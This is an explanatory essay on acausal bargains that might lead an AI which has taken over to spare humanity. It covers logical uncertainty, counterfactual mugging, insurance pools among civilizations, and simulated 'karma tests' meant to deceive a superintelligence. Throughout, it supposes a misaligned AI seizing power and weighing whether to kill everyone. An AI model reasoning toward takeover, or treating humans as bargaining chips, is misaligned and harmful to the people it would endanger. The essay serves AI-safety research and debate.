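Suppose the victorious AI studies its own history and concludes that, given how hard alignment is and how people went about it, every civilization like theirs was bound to fail. Chance then had no part in the AI's victory. Its makers may have thought they had even odds of success, but only because they couldn't calculate the outcome.

They were logically uncertain, meaning they were unsure about something that followed from what they already knew. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes the answer, and observing the world wouldn't help anyone find it, but no computer could finish the calculation. A sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a one in ten chance.

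If a human victory was logically impossible, humans did not win in any branch or on any distant copy of Earth, so an EDT agent that has done the calculation has no reason to spare anyone. To keep the bargain, the AI would have to be updateless about logic as well.

### Omega and the digit of pi

Soon after his first post on counterfactual mugging, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). With his original stakes, Omega asks you for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been even. Before you work out the digit, your expected payoff is the same as with a coin, but a computer can find the digit in a moment.

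One reader asked whether you would still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with "the 10000th positive integer", the smallest non-negative integer, or just 0. Hardly anyone would give up $100 because zero might have been odd. Yet the digit of pi is as fixed as zero is and only takes longer to calculate.

Whether calculating the digit helps you depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega runs a copy of you, tells it that the digit is even, and sees whether it pays. A copy that checks will find that the digit is odd and can infer that it is inside the prediction. It then pays, because that earns the real you $10,000. If the digit is even, the real you checks, finds that Omega told the truth, and keeps the $100. Soares calls this kind of predictor naive, and says that when you face one, you should calculate the digit and pay only if you find that your situation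 is the imaginary one.

A stricter Omega looks at how you reached your decision, and rewards you only if you would have paid whatever your calculation showed.

| What you do | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even | Average beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without regard to the digit | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse without regard to the digit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check, and pay only if it is odd (naive Omega) | +$10,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |
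| Check, and pay only if it is odd (strict Omega) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Against the strict Omega, someone who checks the digit and acts on the result gets nothing whatever the digit is, while someone who never checks does well on average. Checking therefore leaves a person worse off, even though it takes no effort and gives the correct digit.

A commenter on the later LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the strict version makes no sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to know what you would have done after verifying that it was even, but you could never have verified something false. Omega can lie to you if you don't check the digit, but if you do check, Omega has to imagine that your checking went wrong, which gives you reason to doubt your own mind.

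The human winners would have the same difficulty. They live in a world where alignment was possible, and they want to know what a misaligned AI would do in a world where it wasn't. If they simulate the AI faithfully and let it think for long enough, it may work out that alignment was possible and conclude that it is probably in their simulation. It would then spare everyone, even though it would kill everyone if it calculated that alignment was impossible. Winners who overlooked this would reward the AI without saving anyone. Matolcsi suggests that the winners tamper with the AI's estimate of humanity's chances. This would solve the problem, because an AI that knew about the tampering could not use the estimate to tell which world it was in.

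### Holding to odds on something you have worked out

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that a consistent agent has to keep paying. In its example, an AI is about to write a program, P, that will face Omega in its place. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but P will have enough computing power to do so. The AI only has to decide whether P pays when asked, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi at all will take this bet, so it writes a P that pays.

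P then calculates the digit, which becomes as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, and pays anyway. If P could refuse, the AI would have written a program it did not want. An AI that considers the bargain before its takeover is in the same position as P's author, and the far cleverer AI it will become is in the position of P. If it would accept the bargain while it can't tell whether humans could succeed, it will want its later self to spare them even after that self has proved that they couldn't.

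This requires the AI to keep a logical prior, a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that gives some chance to false ones. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a method called logical induction, which assigns such probabilities and improves them as it calculates. It would give a distant digit of pi about even odds of being odd until it could work the digit out, then become nearly certain. But an updateless agent has to fix its probabilities at some stage of this process, and the method doesn't determine which. An agent that stops late already knows the digit, while one that stops very early might give humans even odds of winning but not yet account for the fact that the winners could predict its behavior.

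The agent also faces the problem Schwarz found in FDT, because it must reason from an impossible premise. It has to ask what would happen if humans could align AI, when they provably couldn't.

At a workshop in September 2013, participants discussed a version of the mugging with a logical coin. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from the view that an agent too "stupid" to compute the coin's result should agree to pay. It then recounts a series of ideas about what a smarter agent should do, ending with one that seemed to work. But in 2024 Soares wrote that there was still no great account of logical updatelessness, and that he didn't have a full one himself.

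Wei Dai found that the problem also affects ordinary bargaining. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, AIs with different goals want to agree on what a shared AI should pursue. They can fix the weight of each goal now, but the weights will probably look wrong once they understand the relevant logical facts. They can also let the shared AI choose the weights later, when it knows more. One of the AIs, which wants to make staples, recommends a third option, which is to pretend that they know even less than they do. Dai doesn't say which option is right.

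### Three planets that insure one another

Greenblatt and Soares argued about logical facts of this kind while discussing insurance among civilizations in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Soares had doubted that evolved life elsewhere would spend resources to rescue strangers as foolish as us, and Greenblatt answered that such civilizations might do it to be rescued themselves.

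He imagined a universe containing only three inhabited planets of equal measure. The people on each planet agree that they face a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and the three risks are independent. They would each give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control of its AI will give resources to the AIs that took over other planets in exchange for sparing the people there, as long as those people would have done the same.

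Under the agreement, each planet's people die only if all three planets fail, which happens one time in eight. Their chance of survival therefore rises from 50% to 87.5%. Greenblatt asked whether Soares accepted that the planets would want this deal.

Soares said they would if they had no other options, but he thought the more competent planets could refine their estimates by thinking a little longer. He compared the pool to health insurance. Nobody would enter a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has a tumour the size of a grapefruit in his throat. The smoker might argue that before the others had opened their eyes or felt their own throats, any of them could have been the one with the tumour, so they would have wanted to join a pool. They would answer that they don't smoke. Someone might still give him money out of kindness, but that wouldn't be insurance. In this comparison,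 smoking is being bad at handling dangerous technology, and the tumour is the AI that is about to kill everyone.

Greenblatt replied that the smoker was in the same position as the person in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the mugging depends on whether the 20th digit of pi is odd, Omega didn't know the digit when it made the deal, and you could look it up. He thought this case matched the planets' and was the problem people had designed UDT to solve. In his revised example, each planet can think for a while and learn that its risk is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. None has done so yet, and each puts its risk at 50%. All of them would rather sign the bargain before doing that thinking.

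The smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before his first cigarette. Greenblatt imagined a selfish society where everybody has a one in ten chance of owning a galaxy. Children could promise a millionth of any galaxy they came to own in return for excellent health care if they never got one, and he thought many would sign. He attributed the absence of such schemes in real life to irrationality, legal obstacles and the tendency of people at high risk to be the most eager to join.

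### Being paid to ignore a fact

Soares answered that the strict predictor in the digit-of-pi case is offering to pay you if your decision doesn't depend on the digit, and doesn't mind whether you work it out. When somebody offers to pay you if your reasoning ignores some fact X, you should use reasoning that ignores X to decide whether the payment is worth more to you than knowing X.

In economics, the value of information is how much better you could expect to do if you learned a fact before choosing. In the strict game, knowing the digit would save you $100 half the time, so it is worth $50 on average. Omega's offer is worth $5,000 on average, so you should accept it and ignore the digit.

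Soares added that the offer may be fine for a late digit of pi, to the extent you can tell that nobody picked the digit because it goes against you. But if the fact is closely tied to your ability to reason, you should probably refuse.

He thought the insurance pool failed on this count. As he read it, each member gives up a millionth of its resources and can expect rescue if its own AI kills it. But members must decide without considering how competent they are, and must not reason about the offer very skillfully. He suspected that a civilization with good prospects would already have noticed better uses for those resources. For instance, if a small group of its citizens might launch an AI too early, the civilization could work out what that AI would want and bargain with it directly.

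Greenblatt denied that the pool had to depend on fooling anyone. He proposed that it include only civilizations that look about as competent as ours does to us now. Soares seemed to put the risk of takeover at about 85%, and on that estimate we had a fair chance of being among the civilizations that contribute. Greenblatt also doubted that logic settles the outcome as completely as it settles the digit of pi. Even if the facts about alignment turned out badly, he expected more than one in a thousand of these civilizations to keep control, which he thought would easily be enough to rescue the others.

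That depends on how much the survivors give up. At a survival rate of one in a thousand, each would need to give up about one part in 100,000 of its universe. The people on Greenblatt's planets would give up a hundred times that. Members who give up only one part in a million would fall short by a factor of ten.

Soares still thought that failures across the pool might be extremely correlated, because in many of the futures he feared, a far more capable species could solve alignment but nobody like us could. In the three-planet example, if a single fact of computer science decides all three outcomes, the planets all survive or all die. Each then has a 50% chance of survival with or without the agreement, so the insurance is worthless.

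### The same argument put to the victorious AI

In the bargain for human lives, the AI that won has to honour the old odds, and Greenblatt's argument applies only partly.

His three planets are all real, and whoever survives provides the reward from real resources. That reasoning applies to the AI if failures are only partly correlated, because some humans then succeed and can reward it. But if the AI has proved that people like us always fail, the reward exists only in a logically impossible world, and the AI faces the same problem as in the case of the strict Omega and the digit of pi.

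The smoker's plea is weaker when humans make it to a victorious AI. The AI is like a healthy person who learns she was never going to get cancer and is then asked to pay the smoker's bills. Greenblatt would say she should have joined the pool at ten, before anyone knew. Whether the AI was ever in a similar position depends on what it could work out and when. One commenter argued that an AI can't be sure from the start that humans would fail, since it would at least need evidence of how intelligent they are, so it could commit itself before looking at that evidence. Another replied that superintelligences can take as long as they like to figure things out before they trade. If the AI waits that long, it can still use the argument from P to infer what an earlier version of itself would have wanted, but no earlier version actually made the choice.

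Greenblatt's digit-of-pi example still works if the AI has a logical prior, that is, if it assigns probabilities to such facts before calculating them. But a distant digit clearly has a 50% chance of being odd, and no comparable rule gives the odds that humans could align an AI.

Soares's test of what the information is worth holds up best. Here *p* is the weight that the AI's logical prior gives to humans being able to succeed. Strict winners reward the AI only if its choice doesn't depend on whether humans could succeed.

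- If the AI accepts the offer, it spares humans whatever it calculates. It gives up *c* in the cases where humans couldn't succeed, a loss of (1 − *p*) × *c* on average.
- Using the calculation would save it exactly that much, so (1 − *p*) × *c* is what the information is worth for this decision.
- The offer is worth *p* × *r* × *a*.

So the payment condition is still the test, but with a logical prior instead of an ordinary one. With Greenblatt's figures and even odds, the payment is a hundred times the value of the information.

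This calculation assumes that the AI has no other use for the fact, so Soares's second warning applies here. Whether humans could have aligned an AI depends on how hard alignment is, and the AI needs to know that to keep its own successors loyal. If the bargain made it act in everything it does as though it didn't know, the loss could be far greater than a planet and some delay. A one in a million extra chance of losing its universe to a botched successor would cancel out the whole payment at even odds.

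The winners can ask for less by letting the AI use what it knows about alignment everywhere except in deciding whether to spare humans. Even that is hard to do cleanly. The AI's loss from sparing humans depends on how long it would have waited anyway to make sure its successors shared its goals, and that wait depends on how hard alignment is. To weigh the offer, the AI needs an estimate of *c* that doesn't reveal the fact it has agreed to ignore.

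Another commenter on the exchange suggested a way to draw the line. How a civilization turned out is a matter of physical history, while what kind of AI such a history leads to is partly a matter of logic, and you need both to say much about the outcome. So a trader could take the whole physical history as known and set aside some of the logical facts needed to interpret it. The commenter thought this was much like setting aside a digit of pi, because an aligned superintelligence doesn't rely on its builders' competence when it reasons. That argument is more reassuring about the winners' superintelligence than about the victorious AI, because the failure of the victorious AI's makers concerns its own design.

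The AI also has to consider Soares's other warning, that someone may have picked the question because the answer goes against the AI. Greenblatt's Omega didn't know the digit when it made the deal. The people who write such proposals don't know whether alignment is possible either, but they write them because they fear it isn't. An AI might therefore expect to see more of these offers in worlds where humans were doomed. Matolcsi's post partly answers this concern. He thinks even civilizations that succeed will usually have been unsure beforehand, so some of their members would have made the same offer.

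### Karma tests

A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak*, proposes building convincing imitations of logically impossible worlds. Human winners would one day simulate worlds whose inhabitants believe in a different logic. The simulators could not make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they could edit the inhabitants' minds so that certain thoughts never occurred to them and false theorems seemed to check out. If an inhabitant noticed an inconsistency, the simulators would rewind its thinking and steer it elsewhere.

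The simulators would alter "Kingmaker Logic", the post's name for the part of logic that determines who ends up ruling. Some being would come to believe that it had absolute power and that its rivals could never have won. In one example, a circle of old women has mastered magic and believes mathematics proves that magic must exist. If the women treated the weak kindly, the simulators would reveal themselves and give them resources in the real world. Otherwise, the women would get less, but the simulators would not punish them harshly, because the simulators might be taking a test of their own.

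A victorious AI that had proved humans could never win would have to consider that someone might have tampered with the proof. The author claims only that this is a remote possibility the AI can't rule out, and hopes that it would be enough for the AI to use a billionth of the universe for kindness. That would cover the loss from about five years of delay at Ord's rate, or about five weeks at Matolcsi's highest estimate.

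One commenter objected that humans running odd simulations would be weak evidence of how common such tests are in the universe, especially if the humans ran them to fool a superintelligence. The commenter argued that a powerful civilization that had already solved alignment would have no reason to run them, and doubted that people would ever understand AI minds well enough to deceive every part of one. The author answered that a friendly superintelligence could edit the minds later, that the test subjects could be much less intelligent than the AI the test is meant to influence, and that other civilizations might have conflicts in which one side feared losing everything.

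Matolcsi was more troubled by what the AI would conclude the testers wanted, because an AI that doubts logic itself can't easily tell whether it should protect humans, octopuses or rocks. The author said it should be kind to all weaker agents, since there are some 10²² stars to share. Matolcsi replied that if you loosen the meaning of "agent" and of "existing", there is no longer room for everyone. He added that the AI couldn't assume simple preferences are likelier than complicated ones, because beings with another logic might weigh them the other way round. He thought there was a decent chance that this kind of trade wouldn't work at all. The author then suggested altering only the AI's calculation of its own chance of taking over, and rewarding it for sparing humans in particular. Matolcsi thought this could work but remained unsure.

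Matolcsi recommended that the first bargains be among the winners in branches that split off on the day ChatGPT came out. These winners would then deal with branches that split off earlier, then with worlds that differ in other ways, and eventually with worlds where logic differs. An AI that has proved that no civilization like ours could succeed would find no human winners in the first three groups. It would have to start with worlds where logic differs, the trade Matolcsi put last because he expected it to be the hardest.

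## Whether humans who had won would pay their side

The bargain depends on humans who win keeping their side, and they would be in much the same position as the victorious AI. They would decide after learning that they had won, when their own AI was aligned and no longer a threat. Rewarding a misaligned AI in some other world would use up planets they could settle themselves, and nothing they did could change how that AI treated its humans.

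*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes a laboratory and its AI facing a shared threat. Both know that a reckless developer is two months from building a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy the AI. They could both gain from a deal, but the essay argues that the AI would have no reason to keep it after becoming a superintelligence. Human winners would also have made their promise when they were weak and frightened, and would have to decide whether to keep it once they were powerful and safe.

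### How winning could change their minds

Matolcsi expects his own feelings to change. He is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so he would gladly give up a tiny share of a good future to prevent it. But if he and his friends are still alive in a million years, spending "10 juicy planets" to save one may no longer appeal to him. It is a bad deal under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, and he has become more sympathetic to that view.

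Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. If so, humans who had won would be worse off trading resources in their own world for resources in another, even one for one.

Winners who still cared about people in worlds where humans lost might also find simpler ways to help. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was not sure he would rather pay for humanity's survival in other universes than recreate the Earth as a reserve in his own, which he expected to be a lot easier. Another commenter doubted that any consistent set of values would support the payment, reasoning that anyone who wants at least one Earth to carry on already has that wherever humans win, while anyone who wants as many as possible should use their planets to make more.

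Matolcsi thought this was probably right. But he pictures his moral views as a parliament, and he said that the common-sense views, on which it is wrong to kill his friends and their children, still held far more than one in a hundred million of the seats. If so, he could remain willing to pay after a large change in his views, as long as the change was not total.

### A promise to one's future self

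In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi said that he would put a lot of his resources into the scheme if he lived to see a good future, and he urged others to do the same. In the comments, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris advised against this. He thought people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after they had won, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seemed good. He wrote that acausal trade could be very scary and that he saw no need for stronger commitments.

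Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't make a blanket promise until someone had worked out how to handle blackmail. But he worried that his future self, with nothing at stake, would "think carefully" and decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He suggested a narrower promise to go through with the scheme if no serious new drawbacks appeared and the costs and benefits were about what they seemed in 2024.

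Wei Dai doubted that people could do anything today to bind themselves after the transition to superintelligence, even if they wanted to. Matolcsi had described his promise as "yelling at my future self", and Dai asked why that future self would listen, when a rich adult wouldn't keep a childhood vow to spend everything on comic books. Ben Pace, another commenter, had known adults who made such commitments to themselves, though he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

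Matolcsi accepted that the promise was not binding, but he thought an adult would usually keep the vow he made as a child if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. For an adult with a million dollars, that is one cent. Dai was not persuaded. An adult might pay because he thought he perhaps owed something to his former self, but Dai expected that future people probably wouldn't think this.

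Dai also objected to treating the fraction as small. Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, partly because they run out of good ways to spend it. A future utilitarian spending resources on what he values for its own sake would not have this problem. By Ord's figures, the reachable universe has about 15 billion galaxies, so a hundred-millionth of it is about 150 galaxies. Humans who had won would find it much harder to give up 150 galaxies than a cent.

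Another commenter thought Dai was claiming too much, since most people on the forum who say what they want to happen in the future are trying to make a contract of this kind. The commenter connected this to the debate over value lock-in, where one generation fixes its values so firmly that later ones can't change them.

Matolcsi later narrowed his promise again. He promised that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how scary it was not to know. If no new reason against the scheme has come to light, and it would take only a small fraction of the universe, he will argue for it and spend a significant share of his own resources on it if necessary. He invited readers to signal to future AIs by making similarly vague promises or just marking their agreement. An AI that read this would learn that at least one person was serious, but also that his promise would lapse if anyone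 found a good enough objection.

### What could make the winners pay

How much these doubts matter depends on *a*, the extra chance of a reward that the AI gets by sparing humans. With Greenblatt's figures and *a* equal to 1, the AI should spare humans if its prior gives human-win worlds a weight above about 1%. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the winners will pay, *a* falls to 0.5 and the threshold becomes

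10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁶) = 1/51

or about 2%. Halving *a* therefore makes a difference only if the weight of human-win worlds was already close to the threshold.

Updateless winners would raise *a* the most, because they would pay any AI that had kept its side of the bargain, whatever they had learned since. Soares expects some competent civilizations to rescue their less fortunate counterparts in this way without having promised anything.

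For this reason, Greenblatt thinks that committing in advance helps only people who care much less about other universes than about their own and who follow EDT. Anyone who cares equally about both can decide to pay later. An updateless agent would pay anyway, and a CDT agent has no reason to make a commitment that could only be evidence of what distant agents do. Matolcsi, who expects to care less once his own friends are safe, seems to meet the first condition.

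Winners who follow EDT might treat their own payment as evidence that other winners pay too. Matolcsi argued that people's decision to pay if they win is in this sense partly what saves them if they lose. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman pull a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. In Soares's view, the child's decision has a little in common with the fireman's, but the child deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers whose history split off from ours long ago, but not for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions he thought were strongly correlated with ours.

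A commenter on Redwood Research's blog likewise said that breaking promises to early AIs is evidence that similar civilizations will break theirs. But that is bad news only if keeping such promises makes AIs more willing to trade, and the commenter was not sure that it does.

This evidence also becomes weaker after the winners have made their forecast. They pay only AIs they have found would spare humans, so when they decide whether to pay, they already know what a particular AI would do. Like the players in Oesterheld's game who had heard the prediction, they would learn little about that AI from their own choice. Refusing to pay could still be bad news about AIs they hadn't examined, so winners who follow EDT have a reason to settle their policy before they make the forecast.

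Concern for humans in other branches is not enough to make winners pay, even if they want the bargain to work. A winner who follows causal decision theory could care deeply about the people in lost worlds and still conclude that paying would not help them. She might instead build copies of them in her own branch, which would give no AI a reason to spare the originals. Concern therefore makes winners more likely to pay only if they also reason evidentially or updatelessly, or feel bound by their word.

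Humans with a sense of honour would pay even after they were safe, whatever decision theory they followed. Matolcsi expects to keep such a promise even if trading ten planets for one no longer seems a good idea. But honour would motivate only the people who made the promise, not those born after the transition. It therefore has little effect on *a* unless a few people can pay for the whole bargain.

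Humans who had won may be able to keep their side of the bargain. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi imagined a future in which everyone now alive gets an equal share of the universe. His highest estimate of what the AI would lose through a year's delay is a hundred-millionth of the universe, which would equal the combined shares of 80 people. Donors would have to offer more than that to make up for the chance that the AI never gets the reward and still leave it a profit. Greenblatt's reward of one part in a million would take the entire shares of 8,000 people, or 1% of the shares of 800,000.

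With many donors, no government or majority has to agree to the payment. If each donor independently had an even chance of breaking their promise, the AI would almost certainly get about half the reward. To an AI with linear values, that is worth the same as an even chance of all of it. The payment condition depends on *r* × *a*, so pledges from more people can make up for defaults.

Having many donors doesn't help if they all default for the same reason. Nearly everyone might become a total utilitarian after careful thought, or whoever governs the winners might forbid such payments, and then 800,000 pledges would be worth little more than one. Matolcsi replied to Soares that a future where nobody still disagreed with total utilitarianism, or where those who did could not act on their values, would not sound very glorious. He hopes there is at least a decent chance of a future with more diversity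 of thought, and thinks it very unlikely that nobody would pay in such a future.

### What a young AI could find out

Dai thought the case for sparing humans was much weaker because nobody knows whether humans who had won would pay. Turchin answered that a young AI would not know either, so it would put the chance that they would pay at 0.5 and still want the deal. With Greenblatt's figures, the AI should want the deal if its prior gives worlds where humans win a weight above about 2%.

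But an estimate of 0.5 mostly reflects ignorance, and the AI would have some evidence. It could study how often people have kept promises that nobody could enforce. It could read discussions like this one, in which the most committed person narrowed his promise twice. It could also ask the people under its control, whose counterparts had won in other branches, what they would do. But they would be frightened and have everything to lose, so their answers might not show what they would do after a long period of safety.

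If the winners follow Shlegeris's advice, *a* depends on whether people who have thought about the bargain with the help of an aligned superintelligence still think it is a good one. James Faville, another commenter, argued that successors of that kind would have to carry out the trade, since people today cannot make their decisions depend on those of distant agents. He tentatively guessed that, if nothing that took fewer resources saved humanity from a misaligned AI, there was a 30% chance that some kind of insurance trade would save a substantial part of it.

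Writing the promise into the goals of an aligned AI might also partly answer Dai's objection that nothing can bind the winners, because the AI could keep the promise after people had stopped caring. But this would be a form of value lock-in, and it would commit people to a scheme that Shlegeris thinks they should re-examine first.

Humans who had won would lose nothing by breaking the bargain, because outside Matolcsi's simulations neither side ever sees what the other did. In ordinary trade, a buyer who doesn't pay may end up in court or lose the seller's business. Here each side has to rely on predicting the other, and the human winners can do this much better. They have a mature superintelligence and plenty of time, while the AI must make its largest concessions when it is young and still poor at prediction.

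This creates a problem for Turchin's answer. If a young AI would put the chance of payment at 0.5 no matter what the winners were like, paying would not change whom the AI spared, so even updateless winners would have no reason to pay. An AI that realised this would have to lower its estimate.

Updateless winners therefore have a reason to pay only if the AI's estimate depends on what they would actually do. Greenblatt thinks advance commitments are mostly unnecessary, but that it is still good for people to make clear what their payment policy might be, because this would make the AI's prediction easier. People who pay out of honour would keep their word even to an AI that had only guessed they would.
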